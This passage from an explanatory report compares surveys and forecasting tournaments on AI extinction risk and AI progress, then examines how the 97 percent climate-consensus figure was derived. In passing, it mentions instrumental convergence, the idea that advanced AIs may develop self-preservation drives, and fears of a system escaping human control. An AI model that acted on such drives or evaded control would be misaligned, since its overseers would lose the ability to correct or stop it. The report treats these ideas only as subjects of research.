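The results still conflict somewhat. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most people would expect from misinformation or lost jobs. If researchers believed the 5 percent and ranked their worries by expected deaths, nearly all of them would name extinction. So either most researchers don't rank their worries that way, or they don't hold the 5 percent firmly enough for it to affect what they worry about.

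The first explanation is true of people in general. A family living on a fault line may believe there is a 5 percent chance that an earthquake will destroy their house and still worry most about the mortgage. The second explanation fits the evidence that people's estimates of small probabilities can change enormously with the answer format. Neither survey can show how much each explanation contributes, because the UCL survey had no question about probabilities and the AI Impacts survey had none about respondents' single greatest worry. Asking the same people both questions would help separate the two explanations.

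### The case against asking for probabilities

The UCL team deliberately left out probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had special access to the future, then make them put a number on an event the surveyors have chosen. They say this "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers" and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also cite sociology of technology research predicting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, asking insiders for a precise figure hides their greater uncertainty. Responsible AI UK argues that researchers' views, whatever their worth as predictions, are valuable for showing how people close to the technology see its risks today.

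The complaint about diversity applies more to how people quote the AI Impacts surveys than to the surveys themselves. A median alone hides disagreement, but AI Impacts also publishes the individual answers, which vary widely. The complaint about the choice of event is stronger. A researcher who considers extinction a distraction from real problems can't express that in a question that accepts only numbers from 0 to 100, because an answer of zero would mean that extinction has no chance of happening.

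The same argument limits what the UCL survey can show. If AI researchers have no special insight into whether AI will cause extinction, then it may still happen even though few of them worry about it most. Yet the paper presents the 3 percent as "a corrective" to the focus on long-term risks, and urges policymakers to work on risks "already of clear public concern" rather than speculate about future ones. That may be good advice, but it needs an argument that present harms deserve priority over an uncertain disaster, and a list of what worries researchers most doesn't provide that argument.

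O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rather than as potential superintelligence. That conclusion fits poorly with another of their results: 51 percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

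Most respondents were nevertheless optimistic. Eighty-seven percent thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9 percent thought the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57 and 28 percent. People can hold this optimistic view and still think the risks are high. In a 2025 study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8 percent, and grouped them by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both as high. Another 21 percent were simply positive.

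Grace has in turn criticised the UCL survey's sampling. Posting a paper on arXiv is easier than getting one into a leading conference, and the UCL list includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The UCL paper describes its approach as "purposive, convenience sampling". But 75 percent of its respondents said their job mostly involves AI. Even if none of the others named existential risk, the share among that 75 percent would be only about 4.5 percent (3.4 ÷ 0.75). Including people on the edge of the field therefore can't explain the low figure, though authors at leading conferences might still answer differently from the rest.

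Non-response is a more serious problem. The UCL survey has more respondents than any AI Impacts survey because far more people were invited, but its analysis covers only about one in 23 of them. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers perfectly. The answers are also more than two years old.

### Whether researchers should be concerned

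Surveys that ask people whether they agree with a statement can make concern look very widespread. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 77 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", though its abstract gives the figure as 78 percent.

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The others included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people responded.

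The statement is about what researchers should care about, and someone can easily agree with it without expecting a catastrophe. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Since 77 percent agreed with the first statement, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both, if the same people answered both. The two views are compatible. A civil engineer can believe that newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and that engineers should worry about it.

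The 77 percent is harder to reconcile with the 42 percent who agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Some respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. Others may have agreed with whatever sounded sensible, a known weakness of questions in this format. Only 17 percent agreed with a more specific statement, that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

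O'Donovan and colleagues report that two surveys published in 2025 also found agreement about how to manage AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 of its members. When they had to choose, 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI, so many members' preference for caution did not depend on expecting AGI soon. The Pew Research Center compared the views of the American public with those of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at zero could have given any of these answers, so the results don't show how likely respondents thought extinction was.

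Specialists in AI risk give more alarming answers. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community, run with the research group MIT FutureTech. The experts judged that AI seriously endangers finance, the IT industry and national security. According to MIT Sloan, they assessed each risk under two scenarios and rated catastrophic risks far above the levels that safety standards usually allow. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) adds that they still put the chances of the harms above 10 percent with some mitigations in place.

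These experts already work on AI risk, so their answers can't be taken to represent those of AI researchers generally. The study also used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. This can improve a forecast by letting people catch one another's mistakes, but it also moves their answers closer together, so agreement at the end is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered separately. A catastrophe in finance or national security could also fall far short of human extinction.

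### Does knowledge bring concern?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. Many arguments for extinction risk rely on this idea.

The abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 37 percent knew at least a little about it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it.

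Respondents who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in the answers (the square of −0.23). Some comparisons show larger differences. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that outperform humans, 15 percent (only about four people) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

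Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, concern would spread as more researchers learned the arguments. But the same correlation would appear if people who were already worried about AI read more about its dangers and learned the vocabulary that way.

In an experiment within Field's survey, each respondent rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three of the texts, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, warned about advanced technology. The fourth, a *Wired* article, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a baseline. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and respondents reacted similarly to very different texts.

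This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simplest version of Field's suggestion, that sceptics would change their minds once they encountered the arguments. The reading took less than five minutes, far too little time to learn a field of research. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so only a large effect could have been distinguished from chance.

The link may also come mostly from a few specialists. AI safety researchers know the terms because of their work, and they are very concerned. The shares Field gives for each occupation are consistent with 86 people, 8 of them safety researchers. Asked how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with 5 meaning strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

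Suppose the safety researchers rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, on Field's scale from 0 to 4, and that familiarity made no difference among the others. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.19, most of what Field found. (This assumes a standard deviation of 1.3 points for familiarity, which fits the published shares.) The survey would then show little more than that safety researchers know more about their own field and worry more about AI. Rerunning the analysis without them would show whether familiarity matters among the other respondents.

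Believing that AGI is coming could also produce both familiarity and concern, since it gives people a reason to read about AGI and to worry about it. In the UCL survey, people who held this belief did worry more about existential risk and alignment. People can also agree with an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51 percent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, although only 37 percent knew more about instrumental convergence than its name.

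Neither causal explanation has much evidence yet, and the AI Impacts surveys don't distinguish between them. A better test would follow students whose degree requires a course on AI safety and compare them with similar students who don't have to take it.

### AI that builds AI, and the speed of progress

Twenty of the 25 researchers (80 percent) whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. UCL's figure for existential risk was 3.4 percent, but the two studies differ greatly in how they recruited participants and what they asked. The interviewers invited 182 people, of whom 14 percent agreed. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and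 professional contacts, some of them from a training programme in AI alignment. The interviews were about automating AI research, and participants could name several risks as severe.

Interviews are better at bringing out reasons, and they can record views that a probability of extinction leaves out. Participants most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid AI progress out of public view. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response if a developer crosses them.

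Field (2026) writes in a later summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, that researchers at top AI companies "are worried about automating one job above all others: their own". The study's participants, who were not chosen at random, included seven people then working at such companies and four who had left. The study shows that some people inside the companies have this worry, and why, but not how common it is.

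In the newest survey, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle, who reported the survey on November 7, 2026, took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. Compared with the 35 percent who preferred slower progress in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, that majority might suggest a trend. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the 2024 UCL survey, about four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent said it should.

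But these are three different questions. A researcher happy with the current speed would reject "as quickly as possible" in the UCL survey without wanting anything to slow down. "Slowing or stopping" combines people who want a modest delay with people who want a ban, and it concerns only the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, given how much AI has changed, but showing this would require asking similarly chosen people the same question in both years. Until the November survey's sponsor, sample and exact wording are as easy to find as its headline, "more than half" can't be treated as a measurement of a shift in opinion, though it is a reason to look for one.

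### Two older surveys

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019 about the long-run effects of advanced machine intelligence. The survey had 524 participants, and the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2 percent. AI Impacts found a median of 5 percent among authors from the same two conferences in both 2016 and 2022.

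The gap between 2 and 5 percent could come from the wording, the year, who replied, or a fairly small number of people choosing one round number over another. Still, this survey is the closest thing to an independent repetition of the general impact question, and its result was lower. That supports reading the AI Impacts median as "a few percent" rather than as exactly 5.

The 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which 36 percent of computational linguists said an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war was plausible, is harder to compare with these medians. Its question was broader than the AI Impacts extinction questions because it included catastrophes that leave many survivors, as a nuclear war could, but narrower because it had a deadline and covered only catastrophes that result from decisions made by AI systems.

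A small difference in what people call "plausible" could also have changed the result. Suppose the linguists' private estimates had looked like the 2023 AI Impacts answers to the general impact question, where 38 percent gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Then 36 percent would have agreed if people called a catastrophe plausible once its chance was a little over 10 percent. If the threshold had been 5 percent, a majority of 58 percent would have agreed.

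### Results by type of question

The surveys in the table differ in their samples and dates as well as their questions, so wording can't account for every difference. But the shares from Field come from a single sample and range from 17 to 77 percent depending on the statement.

| What the question asked for | Survey | Number answering (response rate) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greatest worry | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3,718 (4 to 8%, depending on the count) | 3.4% named existential risk |
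| Balance of risks and benefits | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 analysed | 9% thought the risks greater |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 in the whole survey (about 20%) | Median 2% |
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,704 (15%) | Median 5% |
| Whether a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | Michael and colleagues, 2022 | About 5% of the target population | 36% agreed |
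| Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | Field | 111 (10%) | 43% agreed |
| Whether researchers should be concerned about them | Field | 111 (10%) | 77% agreed |
| The most severe and urgent risks, in an interview on automating AI research | Field and colleagues, 2025 | 25 (14%) | 20 of 25 named that automation |
| A choice between acceptable risk and the direct pursuit of AGI | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | 475 | 77% chose acceptable risk |

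## Whether AI researchers can forecast this

Surveyors ask AI researchers about extinction because researchers know how AI systems work, but that knowledge covers only part of the question. Anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to judge what future systems will be able to do and whether their developers can control them. They also have to judge how companies, governments and armies will behave, and whether people could stop a disaster once it had started. A paper at a machine learning conference is good evidence that a researcher understands the technical side, but no evidence that they can predict what an army will do.

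Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops, and that specialists in other subjects have forecast poorly.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than estimates of extinction risk, because some can already be compared with what happened. They also concern the part of the question that AI researchers should know best. If researchers can't predict progress in their own field, there is little reason to expect them to better predict how that progress will affect humanity.

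### Mathematics early, Angry Birds late

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents forecast when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. The surveyors averaged about 250 estimates per task into a single probability curve. For 33 of the tasks, the curve reached 50 percent within ten years. The curves for two mathematical tasks reached 50 percent last, at 22 years (2045) for proving publishable theorems and 27 years (2050) for solving a long-standing open problem.

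The survey defined both tasks strictly. For the open problem, an AI system gets a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". For the theorems, it must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and come up with those theorems itself.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish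 line". The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Because of that guidance, the proof does not strictly meet the survey's definition. But the survey counts a task as "feasible" if a leading lab could do it within a year. A system that can contribute so much to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could probably solve some easier problem on the list without guidance, either now or within a year. If so, the respondents forecast this milestone more than twenty years too late.

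The proof is weaker evidence about the milestone on publishable theorems, and can't show on its own that AI has met it. Any top journal would want to publish the proof, but the milestone requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and to come up with the statements itself. This is one proof, of a statement by Bernhard Riemann. Still, a forecast of 2045 now looks very late.

A forecast of 2050 still leaves some chance of success by 2026. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 50 percent chance within 27 years would imply a 7 or 8 percent chance within the first three. The respondents' combined forecast may have given the early years more weight, because it averages people with very different expectations. An event with a probability of 8 percent is surprising but does not discredit a forecast, and with 39 tasks a few such surprises are normal. It is more telling that one of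 them seems to be the task respondents placed last.

Other milestones have come later than forecast. Patrick Levermore (2023) checked the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey against what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. They had not yet done any of the three tasks in this table.

| Task | When the median respondent of 2016 expected a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|
| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2020 |
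| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 at least half the time, seeing only video of the screen | 2021 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Early 2022 |

Respondents in Grace (2017) rated Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, as the easiest task for AI. They gave AI a 90 percent chance of succeeding at it within six or ten years, depending on how the surveyors asked. They didn't give AI an even chance of proving publishable theorems until 2066, 50 years away.

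Levermore also scored the forecasts as a whole. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability *p* that a forecaster gave each event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Respondents to the 2016 survey had a Brier score of 0.21, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. By Levermore's estimate, they expected about 9 of the 32 milestones to have happened, and 10 had. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times as fast. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander goes further and credits the 352 respondents with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did.

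The respondents' score of about 0.21 is roughly what anyone would have got by giving all 32 milestones the same 31 percent chance (0.31 × 0.69), without knowing anything about the individual tasks. Levermore's method rounds the forecasts down, which counts against the respondents, so they may have done somewhat better. But they seem to have been better at judging the overall pace than at judging which abilities would come first. Levermore found faster progress than they expected in writing and coding, and slower progress in games and robotics.

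### Four months of debate

One could also ask people other than AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared specialists with superforecasters. From June to October, its 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first worked alone and then in teams, where they read one another's reasons and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

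One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The table gives the median answers that Grace and colleagues quote, each with the range in which it probably lies given the size of the group.

| Group | Median | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risk | 2% | 1.00 to 4.03% |
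| AI experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts (15 people) | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the intervals overlap slightly, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The AI experts' 3 percent is close to the 5 percent that AI Impacts got for its 100-year question, which also counted permanent disempowerment. That broader definition may explain some of the difference.

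The two groups also disagreed about risks in general. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The experts' estimates were about twice as high for catastrophe but six times as high for extinction, the more extreme event. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from how people think about extreme events in general, rather than about AI.

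Superforecasters and domain experts debated for months, but Karger and colleagues found that neither group materially changed the other's mind. Debate even pushed the experts further apart on some questions about dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the arrival of advanced AI shrank by 38 percent during the tournament, while the spread among domain experts grew by 35 percent. The experts' spread tripled on a question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. This measure of spread is sensitive to extreme answers, so a few experts who moved to very distant dates could account for much of the increase.

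In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly. Eleven were sceptical of AI risk, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were concerned about it. They too still disagreed widely when the project ended.

These projects did not bring the two sides much closer, so their disagreement more likely comes from different starting assumptions than from not having heard each other's arguments. For example, they may differ on how much weight to give to the fact that humanity has survived every earlier technology. A survey can't show which starting assumption is right, however many people it includes.

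The tournament's participants also did not come close to agreeing on an estimate. The middle 90 percent of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered zero.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Participants finished forecasting in October 2022, a month before the launch of ChatGPT, and they badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

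| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes. Dividing their probability by the superforecasters' in each row gives ratios between about 2 and 4. The ratios could be multiplied only if the outcomes were independent, and all four have much the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. The evidence therefore probably favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor much closer to a single ratio of 2 to 4 than to the product of all four, which is about 65.

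As with AI, domain experts expected more progress in clean technology than superforecasters did, but this time it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' better results on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast.

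Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the trend rule. That supports Grace's hope that a group can be more accurate than its members. The result is less useful for extinction, because nobody can check the group's answer and there is no trend to extend.

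The organisers also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the tournament gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 percent because of their forecasting record, or the AI experts' 3 percent because they did better on questions about AI benchmarks. With only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen, a modest correlation could have gone undetected. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

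### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for new forecasts every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers.

These groups made similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Computer scientists' knowledge of building AI systems did not lead them to expect a clearly different future from the one economists expect. This weakens the case for giving AI researchers' forecasts special weight, at least on the speed and effects of AI. It doesn't show that the forecasts are bad, since all the groups could be equally good.

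The panel also seems to have expected slower progress in mathematics than AI has made. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly counts, and it came within a year and a half of the forecast. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, the median forecast implied about a 9 percent chance of this happening so soon. A quarter of the experts gave 30 percent or less for the whole period.

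The panel's first three rounds covered AI progress, science, and the adoption and social effects of AI, but included no questions about extinction. In the closest question, experts compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies such as electricity, and an expert could answer "as large as electricity" without expecting a catastrophe. The institute has said later rounds will include some questions about risk, though it usually studies risks in separate projects.

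People can easily mistake a forecast for a probability. For example, the institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected its report after readers pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow might still answer 23 percent if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

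### Speed and danger

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress must also have underestimated the danger. The tournament's superforecasters gave Olympiad gold only a 2.3 percent chance, so perhaps their 0.38 percent for extinction is just as wrong. But the two estimates are about different things. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the chance of extinction from AI this century is a product:

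P(extinction by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(extinction | powerful AI)

Suppose a superforecaster thought powerful AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrived, a 0.76 percent chance of causing extinction. The superforecaster's overall estimate of extinction risk from AI would be 0.38 percent. Becoming certain that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 would double that estimate to 0.76 percent, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3 percent. A change in timing alone could raise the estimate from 0.38 to 3 percent only if the superforecaster had started with less than a 13 percent chance of powerful AI by 2100.

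Most of the disagreement could therefore be about how dangerous powerful AI would be once it existed, and a mathematics medal is little evidence about that. Faster progress could increase the danger by leaving less time for safety research and legislation, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. A sceptic can argue that AI has now done things people once associated with superhuman machines, and humanity has survived. People who are worried will reply that they expected a disaster only from a system that can escape human control, not from one that proves theorems under supervision.

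The experts also underestimated AI progress, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent. If faster progress means more danger, both groups should raise their risk estimates, but that would not make 3 percent correct.

The same applies to the AI Impacts surveys. The early proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to distrust the forecast that high-level machine intelligence will not have an even chance of arriving until 2047. It does not show whether the median estimate of 5 percent for extinction is too low or too high, but it weakens the argument that researchers should be believed about extinction because they understand where their field is going.

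### Whether the probabilities have any basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that no group, however skilled, can currently put a number on this risk that governments should act on. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A government that imposes costly restrictions owes people a justification that those who disagree can examine. If the justification is a probability, the government has to be able to say where the number comes from.
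2. A probability can come from past frequencies, as when an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. This requires a set of similar cases, and there is none for extinction caused by AI.
3. A probability can also come from a theory that allows people to calculate it, as physics does for the path of an asteroid. There is no such theory of AI catastrophe.
4. What remains is personal judgement. It could still deserve trust if the forecasters had shown skill at this kind of question, but nobody can measure that skill for an event that is unique or extremely rare.
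5. So governments should not base policy on these numbers.

People do propose similar cases, and Grace and colleagues list reasoning from classes of similar events among the available methods. But the resulting estimate depends mostly on which comparison a person chooses, and that choice is itself a judgement. Comparing AI with a more capable species displacing a weaker one suggests a high risk, while comparing it with earlier inventions that people feared suggests a low one.

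Even forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive suffer from the lack of a theory, though the date should be easier to predict than the consequences. Grace and colleagues cite a review of formal models whose median dates range from 2052, for a model that compares computers with brains, to beyond 3000, for one based on how often researchers have important insights. If models disagree this much about the date, a model of the consequences is unlikely to be reliable.

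Skill at forecasting extinction is hard to measure partly because the probabilities are so small. If one forecaster says 3 percent, another says 0.38 percent, and the event does not happen, their Brier scores differ by less than 0.001. Rejecting the 3 percent forecast at the usual standard of statistical significance would take about a hundred comparable, independent cases in which the event did not happen, since 0.97 to the hundredth power is just under 5 percent, but there is only one future to observe. The tournament's later check found no link between skill on other questions and estimates of extinction risk, so that skill offers no clear substitute. This result, which appeared after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, supports their argument.

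The usual reply is that governments already base policy on guesses. They decide whether to go to war, or how much to spend on guarding against a future pandemic, without frequency data or a tested theory. A government that ignores extinction risk from AI because the numbers are unreliable is still guessing that the risk is small enough to ignore. Grace and colleagues similarly say that there is no established way to make these judgements well, so people have to combine several noisy kinds of evidence, including surveys.

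Narayanan and Kapoor respond by recommending policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. How far this approach helps depends on how great a burden the policy imposes. In a world of eight billion people, a measure that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would prevent about 3 million expected deaths if the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is right, and 24 million if the AI experts' 3 percent is. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would be a small enough burden to justify on either estimate, and it probably has other benefits even if the risk is zero. But the case for a measure as drastic as halting AI development for decades could depend on which estimate is right, so the unreliability of the estimates is a real problem for that decision.

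Calculations of this kind also have the well-known flaw that they can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough. With eight billion lives at stake, even a made-up risk of one in a million comes to 8,000 expected deaths. A government that uses survey figures this way therefore needs some reason to think they are related to the actual danger at all. The reply shows that governments have to judge the risk, but not that a survey median is a good way to judge it.

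## How the 97 percent climate figure was obtained

The 97 percent figure for climate change comes from several studies, none of which involved asking anyone for a probability. In the best known, volunteers read the abstracts of published papers and sorted them by their position on the cause of global warming. In others, pollsters surveyed scientists. People usually quote these studies as a single result, although they counted different things and tested statements of different strength.

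### Sorting 11,944 abstracts

The volunteers took part through Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against mainstream climate science. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* ("anthropogenic" means caused by humans). In March 2012 they searched the Web of Science, a database of academic journals, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on the topics "global warming" or "global climate change". After an update in May they had 12,465 articles. They removed 186 that were not peer-reviewed, 288 that were not about the climate itself, such as studies of public opinion, and 47 that had no abstract, leaving 11,944.

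Two volunteers rated each abstract. They could see the title and the text, but not the authors, the journal or the date. They noted the subject and then chose one of seven levels of endorsement. The table shows the final count at each level.

| Level | Position of the abstract | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | States that humans are causing warming, without saying how much of it | 922 |
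| 3 | Implies that humans are causing warming | 2,910 |
| 4 | Takes no position, or calls the cause uncertain | 7,970 |
| 5 | Implies that humans have had a minimal influence | 54 |
| 6 | Explicitly rejects or minimises the human influence, without a figure | 15 |
| 7 | States that humans are causing less than half of the warming | 9 |

An abstract recommending that farmers store carbon in soil to limit climate change would count as level 3, an implicit endorsement, because storing carbon helps only if carbon emissions cause warming. Three-quarters of the endorsements were at this level.

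The two raters at first chose different levels for 33 percent of the abstracts. They then compared their reasons anonymously and could change their ratings, which cut the disagreements to 16 percent, and a third person settled the rest. Cook's team also reread 1,000 of the 7,970 level 4 abstracts and found five that called the cause of warming uncertain, from which they estimated a total of 40.

So 3,896 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, 78 rejected it, about 40 were uncertain and 7,930 took no position. Dividing the endorsements by all the abstracts gives one answer, and dividing them by only those with a position gives another:

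3,896 / 11,944 = 32.6%

3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 97.1%

The second calculation produced the 97 percent figure. Both calculations are correct, and so is a third that counts every abstract that did not reject the proposition, which gives 99.3 percent. Cook and colleagues published the first two shares side by side in their summary, but other people usually leave out the words "among abstracts expressing a position" when they quote the result.

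The 97.1 percent is a share of papers, whereas NASA's version of the claim is about scientists. A researcher who wrote ten of the papers counts ten times. Cook's team also counted authors, and 98.4 percent of those whose abstracts took a position endorsed human-caused warming. This share is slightly higher because the endorsing papers had an average of 3.4 authors, compared with two for the rejecting papers.

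### Why most abstracts took no position

Cook and colleagues suggest that scientists left their position on the cause of warming out of 7,930 abstracts because they write about unsettled questions and don't repeat what their readers already accept, rather than because they had doubts. A biologist studying how warming affects fish doesn't need to discuss its cause. More than half of the level 4 abstracts were about the effects of climate change.

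The team tested this explanation by emailing 8,547 authors and asking them to rate their own papers based on the full text. About 1,200 (14 percent) replied, rating 2,142 papers. By these ratings, 62.7 percent of the papers endorsed human-caused warming, 35.5 percent took no position and 1.8 percent rejected it. Of the papers whose abstracts had seemed to take no position, 54 percent endorsed it. Many abstracts had therefore left out the paper's position because they were short. Of the papers that took a position, 97.2 percent endorsed human-caused warming, almost the same share as before.

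The authors also reported more rejections, counting 39 where the volunteers had found 12 among these 2,142 abstracts. Reading only abstracts misses dissent as well as agreement, though here the two effects nearly cancelled out.

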